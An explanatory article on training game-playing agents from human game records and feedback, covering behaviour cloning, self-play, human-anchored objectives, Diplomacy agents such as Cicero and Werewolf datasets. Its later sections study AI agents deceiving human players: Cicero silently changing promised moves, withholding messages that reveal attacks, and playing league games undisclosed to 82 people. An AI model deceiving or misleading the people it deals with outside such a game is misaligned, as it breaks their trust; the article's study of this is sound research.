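# Training game-playing AI agents on human game records and human feedback

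## Background: kinds of human game data and how agents learn from them

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses a player's moves and, in some games, talks to the other players. Many developers train these agents on game records, which store the moves, messages, votes or screen recordings from games people played, along with the outcomes. Some developers also use human feedback, meaning people's judgments of how well a person or an agent played. Much recent work builds agents on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, and has them play games where several players cooperate with, persuade or deceive one another.

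### One vote, four kinds of data

Werewolf, also known as Mafia, is a social deduction game in which players with hidden roles talk and vote to find out who is on which side. In the nine-player version, three werewolves know one another, while six villagers know only their own roles. One of the villagers, the Seer, may check one player's identity each night. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes one such game as an example of its training data. Players 3 and 8 die on the first night. The next day, player 7, a werewolf, speaks last, claims to be the Seer, and says that a night check showed player 5 to be a werewolf. Player 7 also names player 6, a fellow werewolf, as a likely suspect, then votes for player 5.

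The simplest record of this moment is the action, "player 7 votes for player 5", stored with the situation in which it happened. Actions are easy to log and leave little room for dispute, but they omit a lot, since this vote on its own looks like any villager's guess.

The discussion around a vote can reveal that the vote was the last step in a deception. Recorded discussion is also available in bulk. The dataset behind *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) covers about 18,800 sessions from an online platform, including votes, skill use and about 6,000 hours of speech transcribed by software. Data collected at this scale is noisy, however. In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) report idle chatter, dropped connections and unserious moves in that dataset.

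Players' own written reasons are much scarcer. Ye and colleagues asked 17 experienced players to write down their reasons for each decision. Player 7, for example, wrote that a Seer who has exposed somebody must vote for that person or lose the good players' trust, which is reasoning that appears in neither the vote nor the speech. The collection holds 331 games for training and took more than 1,000 hours. In *InMind*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) studied one player in more depth, over 30 games of Avalon, a related game in which a hidden team sabotages missions. They gathered 160 round-by-round accounts of that player's beliefs and plans. Three expert annotators coached the player on how to write these accounts, so they partly reflect the coaching.

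Finally, another person can judge the vote. Nobody judged player 7's, and Ye and colleagues later labelled good and bad play using fixed rules, vote counts and checks by another language model. Song and colleagues collected outside judgments from more than 100 hours of televised Werewolf. Annotators marked the decisive moments of each game's best player, and the programme's host explained afterwards what the players had been doing. People can also judge agents. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had human evaluators assess theirs for strategic competence, persuasiveness and social usefulness. Such judgments matter because the final result is a poor guide to one person's play. As Song and colleagues point out, a player who decides badly can still win with strong teammates.

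### How an agent learns from them

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. On player 7's turn, s contains the player's secret role, the two deaths and the day's speeches. A policy might give a probability of 0.6 to voting for player 5 and divide the rest among voting for the other survivors and abstaining.

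Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. With N recorded decisions, training searches for the network settings θ that make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss is minus the mean log-probability that the policy gives to the human action. If the policy gave 0.6 to player 7's actual vote, that vote adds −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to the sum. If it gave only 0.1, the vote adds 2.30, and training adjusts the network more strongly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that language models are trained on text with the same loss, so for a language model, behaviour cloning is supervised fine-tuning on human play. The "action" can then be a whole passage. Ye and colleagues put the notes and the reason before the vote in each training example, so their clone learns to write out its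 thinking before it names a player.

Reinforcement learning does not require human actions to copy. It scores a policy's actions and adjusts the policy to obtain more reward, such as wins. If a werewolf agent in seat 7 makes a false claim and the werewolves win, training makes that claim and the agent's vote more likely in future games. It also makes any foolish statements the agent made more likely, because every speech and vote is rewarded according to the same final result. Zhang and colleagues used this approach in six social deduction games, training one player among fixed language models with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and finished at about 0.38. Offline reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a fixed set of recorded games, with no new play during training.

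In self-play, copies or earlier versions of one agent fill all nine seats, and their games are used for training. If the agent in seat 7 falsely claims to be the Seer, the game shows whether the claim fools the agents in the other seats, but not whether it would fool people.

Preference data consists of labels from judges, who mark which of two pieces of play is better or whether a single piece is acceptable. For example, an expert might prefer player 7's vote for player 5 to an abstention, or mark the vote as acceptable. A developer can train an agent directly on these labels or use them to build a reward model, a network that scores new play in place of the judges.

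### Why a clone tends to play worse than its teachers

The cloning loss measures how closely the agent matches the person's actions, so a blunder in the records counts as a correct answer. Even in expert records, Ye and colleagues found both good and poor decisions, from winners and losers alike. The same problem arises in robotics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that human demonstrations contain errors and mix the styles of different operators, so a robot with a low prediction error has not been shown to be competent until it has carried out the whole task.

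When the records mix players of different skill, how well a clone plays depends on how it chooses its actions. Suppose player 5 is the best vote for seat 7, strong players cast that vote nine times in ten and weak players three times in ten, and the records hold equal numbers of both. If nothing in the situation shows which sort of player is acting, the best-fitting clone gives that vote a probability of 0.6. When it samples its actions from these probabilities, it plays worse than the strong players and better than the weak ones. If it instead always takes its most probable action, it votes for player 5 every time, more reliably than even the strong players, because it no longer reproduces their occasional lapses.

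Something similar happens in chess. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Maia engines, each trained to imitate players in one rating band using roughly 10 million online games between them. The weakest Maia models, when set to favour their most probable moves, appear to beat the players they imitate. But the model for the highest band, 1900 to 1999, is clearly weaker than the players it imitates, except in very fast games, where players have little time to think. Go clones trained on top-level games have likewise reached only a middling expert level.

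Jacob and colleagues suspect that strong players are harder to match because they plan several moves ahead, whereas the clone chooses a move without looking ahead. When they gave the Maia models a short look-ahead search, accuracy in predicting the moves of 1100-rated players rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%, while for 1900-rated players it rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. The gains are small but grow with the players' rating, as they should if planning is the reason. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that clones also fall short of the people they copy in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances.

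The best-known failure is drift, in which a small error takes the clone into a situation its teachers never encountered. The records don't show what to do there, so another error becomes more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each step of a T-step task while it is still on the teacher's path. The chance that it slips at some point is at most about Tε, and after a slip it may get everything wrong for up to T steps, so the expected number of errors can reach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a clone that stayed on the path would make 0.1 errors per game on average, but with drift the expected number can be as high as 10.

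Ross and colleagues also showed the effect in a kart-racing video game, Super Tux Kart. A person drove, and a simple program learned to steer from the screen images. More laps by the person did not reduce the program's falls from the track, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues fixed this by letting the program drive, asking the person for the right steering at the places it reached, adding those answers to the data and training the program again. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its clone would get stuck against obstacles because it had not learned how to get over them from there. The method needs a teacher who is available during training, which an archive of finished games cannot provide.

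How inevitable is drift? Less than the classic result suggests, according to Foster and colleagues. They studied the log-probability loss given above, with one network handling every step of the game and a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation. They also assumed that the set of policies the network can represent, written Π, includes the teacher's. For a finite set, the gap between the teacher's expected score and the clone's is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

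8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the range of the total score, |Π| the number of policies in the set and n the number of recorded games. The length of the game does not appear. For a game that ends in a win or a loss R is simply 1, and a long game is no harder to clone than a short one.

Human records fit these assumptions poorly. People do not act the same way twice, and for teachers with some randomness the guaranteed gap shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many games. The guarantee is also relative to the teacher, so a perfect clone of mediocre players is mediocre. It also assumes that the clone will play the same game that produced the records. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) deals with the case where the environment changes between training and use. It still lists compounding error as the classical limit of cloning, but notes the newer theory. In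 a game with several players, the others are part of the environment, so new opponents change it. Ye and colleagues saw an effect of this kind. A model that had only cloned people or played itself did well in the familiar case, when two players claimed to be the Seer, and much worse when one player or more than three did.

### Winning, and playing well with people

Human data can serve two aims, and an agent may do well on one and badly on the other. If the aim is to win, human play is a starting point that the agent may surpass. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo started from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. If the aim is to play well with people, or like them, the task depends on what people do. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local convention for who goes first, however good its own solution may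 be.

Playing well with people is also different from playing like them. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that the best partner for people is usually an agent that responds well to human play, which it need not imitate. A villager facing player 7, for example, doesn't need to lie as player 7 does, but it helps to know that a false Seer will vote for the accused. The two aims don't always conflict. In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found settings at which their search won more than 90% of games against the plain clone and still predicted human moves better than the clone did.

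Self-play can be enough for the first aim when a game has two players and one side's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call this a two-player zero-sum game. Sound self-play methods for such games converge to an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and in a balanced game a player who follows an equilibrium policy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case: a player who throws each shape a third of the time breaks even against anybody. If there are several equilibria it does not matter which one training finds, since all have the same value and a policy from one is safe against a policy from another. (Safe is all it is. The same player also only breaks even against someone who always throws rock, and data on that person's habits would be worth having.)

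When players can gain from agreeing, the equilibrium that training finds matters a great deal. For example, suppose two players have claimed to be the Seer, and two villagers, the agent and its partner, must vote together to have any effect. They can back the first claimant or the last. Each cell gives the agent's reward, then the partner's. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Partner backs first claimant | Partner backs last claimant |
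|---|---|---|
| **Agent backs first claimant** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent backs last claimant** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matching votes are equilibria. Backing the last claimant gives a higher average reward if the partner does so more than 40% of the time, because at 40% the two choices are equal (3 × 0.4 = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2). An untrained agent that starts above 40% will therefore drift in self-play towards backing the last claimant, until it gets the maximum reward of 3 in every game with its copy. Self-play tests would then show a perfect score. But if the agent plays with people who back the first claimant 90% of the time, its average reward drops to 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. An agent that always backs the first claimant would get only 2 per game in self-play, but would average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 with the same people.

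The people's habit is a convention, a shared way of playing or signalling that works only if the other players follow it too. An agent could learn it from a few dozen recorded votes, but not from more self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people, even with infinite computing power. Their clearest example is language, since agents that invented their own signals from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. One solution is to train the agent to maximise reward while penalising it for straying from an anchor policy cloned from human play.

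The number of sides does not reliably show which situation a game is in. Six-player poker has six sides, and self-play has worked well there because the players have so little reason to cooperate. Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, behaves like a two-player game as long as teammates share everything they know. Werewolf also has two teams with opposed interests, but the villagers cannot pool their knowledge when they do not know who the other villagers are, so they have to coordinate through talk, which depends on conventions.

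### The data-centric approach

One response to the gaps and errors that clones inherit from their records is to improve the records. The data-centric approach tries to get better results by changing how data is collected, cleaned, labelled and selected, more than by changing the learning algorithm. The idea that data quality matters is old, but the term "data-centric" is recent, and both *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (2022) and *Data-centric AI* (2023) credit its popularity to a campaign by the computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues. The campaign was aimed at researchers' habit of taking a standard dataset as given and competing to build a better model for it. The survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objects that a fixed dataset may be too narrow, too easy or too unlike the real problem, and that a better model doesn't fix these flaws.

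*Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines data-centric AI as keeping the model fixed while varying the quality and quantity of the data. Like the 2023 survey, it treats this approach as a complement to work on models. The definition implies a test in which agents are trained with the same algorithm on different data and compared against the same opponents. For Werewolf, a researcher could train one network on the votes and speeches alone and an identical one on the same games with the written reasons added, then attribute the difference in win rate to the reasons.

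The kart experiment passes this test fairly well, although it predates the slogan. The steering program stayed the same, and only the moments of driving that the person labelled changed. Ye and colleagues meet the test only partly. They kept one 14-billion-parameter model and one training method (KTO, which learns from single labels of acceptable or unacceptable play) and varied the source of the labelled play. The average win rate was 53.4% with play from games against a mixed pool of other models and 48.3% with play from self-play games. With labels from the annotated human games and no new play, it was 37.4%, well below the clone's 49.9% before this training. This result is striking if one expects human data to be best by default, but Ye and colleagues report equal amounts of data (20,000 examples) only for the two versions trained on new play, and the clone had already learned from the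 annotated games once.

Few game studies isolate the effect of the records. A new agent usually combines new records with a newer base model and a new training method, so its win rate reflects all three. For example, the two Werewolf collections described above were used to train different kinds of agent. The agent trained on the 18,800 recorded sessions has separate components for reasoning about the game and for speaking, while the one trained on the 331 annotated games is a single language model that does both. A match between them therefore cannot show whether many rough records are worth more than a few careful ones.

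## Diplomacy: learning from players' moves and messages

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who need not keep their promises. All players then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Equal forces block each other, so a player acting alone makes little progress and needs allies, even though only one player can win. Most games end without an outright winner. A common rule then gives each player a share of the score proportional to the square of their centre count. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. In the "no-press" version,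 players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

### Self-play from scratch

Conventions aside, the number of possible moves makes self-play hard in Diplomacy. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, and an attack may work only if several units receive exactly matching orders. Earlier agents took their candidate moves from networks trained on human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. DORA found new candidates by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in moves it already rated highly.

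In a two-player version, France against Austria, this was enough to beat the best human players. They could practise against DORA as much as they liked beforehand, but DORA still took an average of 87% of the score over 26 official games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues played one copy of an agent against six copies of another. One opponent was SearchBot, which learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. They also trained a "human-started" agent, which began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

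| Single agent | Six others | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run is alone |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

A single DORA scored less than an equal share when it played against six SearchBots. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, since a lone SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Even two versions of DORA trained identically except for the random seed each did badly against copies of the other.

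The support rule is one source of such clashing conventions. When two players want to take a region from a third, either can attack while the other supports, but the support counts only if it matches the attacker's move. A newcomer whose habit differs from the group's keeps supporting attacks that the other players don't make.

The agent that started from human data did far better among SearchBots. Its best version kept using the original network, trained on human games, to propose moves throughout training, and its developers stopped training early. Both choices limited how far the agent could move away from human play.

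### The human-anchored objective

A more direct method is to put a price on leaving human play. Take one decision and hold the other players' behaviour fixed. Let u(a) be the expected value of action a, and τ(a) the probability that the anchor policy, a clone of human play, gives to that action. The agent picks the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σₐ π(a) u(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the KL divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

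The probabilities must add up to 1. The standard method adds a multiplier μ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

u(a) − λ log( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ − μ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ) times a constant that is the same for every action. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(a) = τ(a) exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ_b τ(b) exp(u(b)/λ)

So π(a) is proportional to the action's human probability times a factor that grows with its value.

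Suppose people choose the first of two actions nine times in ten, so τ = (0.9, 0.1), but the first action is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. With λ = 5, the factor for the second action is e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, and its probability rises only from 10% to about 12%. With λ = 0.5, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4 and the probability is 45%. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability exceeds 99.9%. An action that has zero probability under the clone stays at zero however good it is.

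In a real turn the other players also adjust. Jacob and colleagues handle this with an algorithm called piKL, which gives every player an anchored objective and runs for many rounds. In each round, every player shifts towards actions that have done well against the others' play so far, with a penalty for moving away from the anchor. The final policy is the average over all rounds. They prove that its KL divergence from the anchor ends up no greater than D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the possible rewards, so doubling λ halves the bound.

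They then measured how well piKL, at different settings, predicted people's orders in 226 no-press games and how well it scored against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a lighter anchor, λ = 0.001, it beat the same kind of search without an anchor by about 5% in score and about 6% in prediction accuracy. DORA predicted only 29.1% of people's orders.

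Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally ready to give up a habit for a better move. Bakhtin and colleagues, in their 2022 work on no-press Diplomacy, instead draw λ from a distribution in each round, which assumes that some players follow habit and others look harder for the best move. In the example above, an equal mixture of λ = 5 and λ = 0.1 gives the second action a probability of about 56%. A single λ of 0.41 gives the same figure, so the two models can't be distinguished from this decision alone. But if the second action is worth 5 instead of 1, the single λ gives it more than 99.9%, while the mixture gives it only 62%, because half of the assumed players still act mostly out of habit. An agent that plans with the mixture therefore allows for partners and opponents who miss even an obvious move.

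The agent predicts the other players using the whole range of λ but doesn't have to play like them. It chooses its own move with a λ at the low end, usually 0.0001 on a scale where a whole game is worth 1. The same anchoring also improved play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

### The no-press tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues built this method into self-play training, keeping the human anchor fixed throughout, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. They first tested it in games among agents drawn at random from a mixed pool. Its two versions, which used different ranges of λ in training, averaged 29% and 28%. An agent with the same network design that started from human play and then trained without an anchor averaged 15%, hardly better than the 13% for DORA, which used no human data. Starting from human play therefore helped little by itself, because the agent drifted away from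 it during unrestricted self-play.

A tournament with 62 people followed. Four agents played 50 games each, and each of the 200 games had one agent and six people. The people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Organisers paid them by the hour so that nobody had a financial reason to collude.

| Agent | Method | Average score | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored self-play, higher λ values in training | 27% | 1 |
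| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored self-play, wider range of λ | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the plain clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The ranks are among the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games. They are based on Elo ratings, which account for the strength of each player's opponents and, in this tournament, the powers the player was assigned. A person who averaged 25% over 13 games came second.

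The standard errors on the agents' averages are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or show a clear difference between it and BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between DORA and the agents that used human play is much wider. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest agent, and a Diplodocus version as the one they would most like to work with.

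### How Cicero works

In the full game, players also talk to each other. In 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, presented Cicero, an agent that negotiates in English. Like some Werewolf agents, Cicero separates planning from speech.

Cicero's game records come from webDiplomacy.net, where people play online. They cover 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in all. The team took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict each message from inputs that included the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating.

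A clone that sees each player's rating need not average the strong and weak play mixed together in the records. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) sorted players by rating into five groups of roughly equal size, according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. During play, they always gave Cicero's model the label for the top group. Such a label steers a clone towards the best players in the archive but does not help it surpass them. The team did not report a version without the label, so its contribution is unknown.

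A model trained only to imitate human messages would write plausibly but without following any plan. Cicero's developers therefore wanted the model to write messages that matched a given set of intended moves, called an intent. Training it required an intent for every message in the archive, but the archive held only messages and final orders. Final orders make poor labels because the sender may have lied in the message or changed plans later in the turn.

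The team trained a second model to predict the orders that a conversation implied, and used its predictions as labels. They first removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, meaning those the dialogue model predicted were most likely to draw a complaint about lying. When labelling a message, they hid everything that came after it and added an invented exchange in which both players confirmed their orders. On 194 messages labelled by hand, a basic version of this model recovered the right orders 77% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87% when they started from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages, to 93% when they added the invented confirmations, and to 97% when they also removed the turns that looked dishonest. The last two gains are examples of the data-centric approach.

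The labels improved the messages too. Two expert players, both on the team, judged messages for 126 situations without knowing which model had written each one. When the model saw the board but no intent, 83% of its messages agreed with the agent's plan and 29% were of notably high quality. With intents, the figures were 93% and 37%.

Cicero chooses its intents by planning during the game. Each time it sends or receives a message, it predicts what every other player will do and looks for its own best moves in response. It makes these predictions using piKL, with an anchor that depends on both the conversation and the board.

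A plain clone is easy to fool. In one test position, the clone playing England gave a 94% probability to sending an army to Norway. Then Russia thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium instead. England had agreed to nothing, but the clone now gave the move to Belgium an 85% probability. Brown and colleagues suggest that people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the clone learned to treat the thanks as proof of one. Cicero's planning also weighs what each move is worth to the player, which removes this weakness.

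Cicero's values come from self-play without messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. An anchor trained on the orders of all seven players together partly makes up for the missing messages. If allies' orders tend to match in human games, the anchored self-play keeps that pattern. Values learned only from human games worked less well, since about 100,000 final scores give little information about any single position. When the team used them in place of the self-play values, Cicero's average score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

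To write a message, Cicero pairs its own planned move with a move for the recipient. It picks the move that benefits Cicero most from those that the recipient is likely to make and that a person might suggest. The language model then turns the pair into text.

Filters then check the text. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real human messages from damaged ones (for example, with the wrong place name), screen for nonsense. They caught 83% of the nonsense in a test on 362 messages and rejected 53% of the messages they checked in live games. Another filter rejects messages that contradict the intent. A third estimates how a message would change the recipient's play and drops the ones that would hurt Cicero most, such as one that reveals an attack.

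The archive did not record when turns began and ended, so a model trained to time Cicero's messages often scheduled them too late. The team used a short fixed delay instead. The best players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so the team also added rules that made Cicero start more conversations.

### The league result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as more than double the human average, which is correct but slightly flattering. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's high scores lowered its opponents' average. Cicero's average was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

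Cicero's often-cited top 10% finish is among participants who played more than one game, ranked by average score. Among all 83 participants it came tenth, though six of the nine people above it had played only once. Among the 19 with at least five games it came second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament ranked its 21 participants by the average of their best three games, which rewards a few excellent results more than steady ones.

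Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure of fast games helped hide Cicero's occasional mistakes, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder. Cicero also reasoned about a conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how a message might build or damage a relationship over the rest of the game.

### Players' messages and consent

Players wrote the 12.9 million messages privately, and a language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. Before passing the messages to Meta, webDiplomacy removed account identities and used software to redact personal details. In a test on 100 games, the software caught everything that people had redacted by hand. If those games were a random sample, this result is still compatible with missed details in up to about 3% of games, or some 1,200 of the 40,408. As further safeguards, Cicero could not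 generate the redaction marker, and a filter blocked email addresses, web links and common names.

Brown and colleagues wrote that only they would have access to the messages, that they would use them only for this project, and that they would not release them publicly. Meta later shared records with at least one outside group. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) thank Meta in the acknowledgements of *More Victories, Less Cooperation* for access to more than 40,000 games from the site.

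Redaction doesn't remove the players' language habits from the messages. In the archive, 75% of the pronouns the team counted were masculine and 1% were feminine, and Cicero overused "he" when it wrote about other players. The archive also contained abusive language, which the team blocked with lists of words and phrases.

The league players, by contrast, dealt with the agent directly. The site tells users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told the players that a particular game included an AI. The team informed them after the experiment ended and asked for consent to publish their conversations. It said it waited because it wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and because it expected players to treat a known AI differently. In an earlier no-press experiment, some had tried to find the agent so they could attack it. According to Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI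 can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, the team also knew that Cicero was not ready to pass as human under questioning. No message during the 40 games showed that a player had recognised Cicero, although one person voiced a suspicion after a game.

The secrecy made the comparison with people fairer, but it also meant that 82 people negotiated with a program without having agreed to do so in that particular game.

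### Tactics, talk and deception

An agent with excellent tactics could win while negotiating poorly, so a high score doesn't show that Cicero negotiates well. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the other seats. This time the players knew an AI was taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had each person enter planned orders before talking began, and they took Cicero's plans from its intents. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient adopted it and had not already planned to. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9% of its attempts.

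The same researchers also ran 180 games in which Cicero agents played all seven powers. Only three of the seven could send messages. Depending on the game, these three sent normal messages, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old games. The best of these conditions added about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, which is within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy. This inference is weaker for games with people, however, because messages have little effect on Cicero. Brown and colleagues found that sending many more messages to Cicero agents hardly changed the result.

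Imitation agents, by contrast, are too easily swayed by messages. Playing with six of them, Cicero averaged 32.0% when it sent messages and 13.7% when it did not. The number of messages mattered far more than their content, and removing the intents did not hurt Cicero's results. The imitation agents had apparently learned that people who write a lot tend to be friendly.

The best evidence that talking helped Cicero comes from the league games. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any conversation. Talking raised the number of successfully matched support moves between Cicero and other players from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, still below the human players' average of 3.5. Neither team tested a silent Cicero against people in the full game, which would have shown how much of its score depended on talk.

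Whether Cicero deceived people depends partly on what counts as deception. Popular Science put "deceit" in its headline, while Bakhtin and colleagues call the agent "largely honest and helpful". They base this on its design, in which Cicero writes each message to fit the move it plans at that moment. But it plans again after every message, so it can promise a move it plans to make, then find a better one and never mention the change. It also holds back messages that would give away an attack. A player may well feel deceived, even though each message was written to fit Cicero's plan at the time.

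Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to count broken commitments, cases in which a player agreed to a move and then did something else, whatever the reason. Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to one another. These rates are rough, since only about half of the cases the software flagged were real and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones, but they are not evidence that Cicero broke commitments more often than people did.

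The players thought the opposite, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. Knowing that an AI was present may have made them suspicious. They were also poor at detecting lies, correctly identifying only five in 2,276 messages between people. The players admitted to lying more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to people. Players sent Cicero more than twice as many messages, but they also lied to it at a higher rate, in about 5% of messages compared with 2% of those to people.

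### General language models without the archive

By 2025, general language models could play full Diplomacy without training on the webDiplomacy archive. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text and lets a model negotiate and give orders. They refined the description until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish games with no special training. Larger models played best, and smaller ones played adequately. These models still relied on human data, since their training text probably includes discussions of Diplomacy, but nobody had to collect private messages to teach them the game.

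Finishing a game is much easier than matching Cicero's league result. Duffy and colleagues compared language models only with one another, so their results don't show whether such a model could compete with experienced people or follow their conventions. Researchers also continued to use special training for the no-press game. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose orders and still treated Cicero, then almost three years old, as the state-of-the-art opponent.

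## Werewolf: recorded sessions and annotated expert games

Werewolf players have much less hard evidence than Diplomacy players, who can soon tell from each turn's orders whether someone kept a promise. In Werewolf, roles stay hidden, a vote can be a bluff, and players judge one another mostly by what they say. An agent therefore needs records of speech. The background section introduced two collections of these records, which were gathered in opposite ways.

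*Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, by Shuang Wu, Liwen Zhu and colleagues, uses games between strangers, while Ye and colleagues use games between experts.

| | Wu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | About 18,800 | 331 for training, 51 for testing |
| Players | Users of an online platform | 17 experienced players |
| Speeches used to train language models | About 260,000 | 3,759 |
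| Players' reasons | None | Written down during play |

Two villagers besides the Seer have special roles. One is the Witch, who has one potion that saves the werewolves' victim and another that kills a player. The other is either a Guard, who can protect one player each night, or a Hunter, who can shoot a player when leaving the game. The villagers win when all three werewolves are out. The werewolves win when all three ordinary villagers or all three villagers with special roles are out.

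### Recording strangers' games

To build the FanLang-9 dataset, Wu and colleagues recorded about 7,000 hours of games in spectator mode on the Fanlang platform and used an automated app-testing tool to capture votes and the use of special abilities. The dataset is far larger than earlier collections, such as the 48 game logs used to train the agent Deep Wolf.

Werewolf players use jargon that ordinary speech recognition gets wrong. For example, they call a player whom the Seer has cleared "golden water". The team gave the recogniser a list of common game terms from strategy guides and books, and trained it further on 127 hours of annotated speech. The character error rate fell from 4.5% to 3.7%. Most of the remaining errors are probably harmless, but a wrong seat number in an accusation changes who is being accused.

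The transcripts were also hard to use directly because the speeches in a single game often exceed 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and are full of digressions, rhetorical questions and lies. Wu and colleagues therefore split the agent into three parts, called the Listener, the Thinker and the Presenter.

The Listener is a language model that summarises each speech in under 200 words and then turns the summary into a grid. Each row is a player, and each column is an attribute such as role or past actions. If player 7 claims to be the Seer and accuses player 5, the grid lists player 7 as the Seer and player 5 as a werewolf. The grid contains only what the speaker asserted, whether or not it is true. Cicero's intents contain only planned moves, so they would leave out these claims about identity.

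The Thinker reads the grids and the state of the game. It chooses votes and night actions, and it also fills in a grid of its own as an instruction for the agent's next speech. Each cell of that grid is a choice from a short list, so the Thinker can learn to fill it in by behaviour cloning, just as it learns to vote. Its full training loss has three parts:

L = α·L_BC + L_RL + β·L_id

L_BC is the cloning loss on human decisions, L_RL is a reinforcement learning loss from self-play, and L_id measures errors in guessing the other players' roles. α and β set the weights. As long as α is above zero, the combined loss penalizes moving away from human play, much as an anchor policy does.

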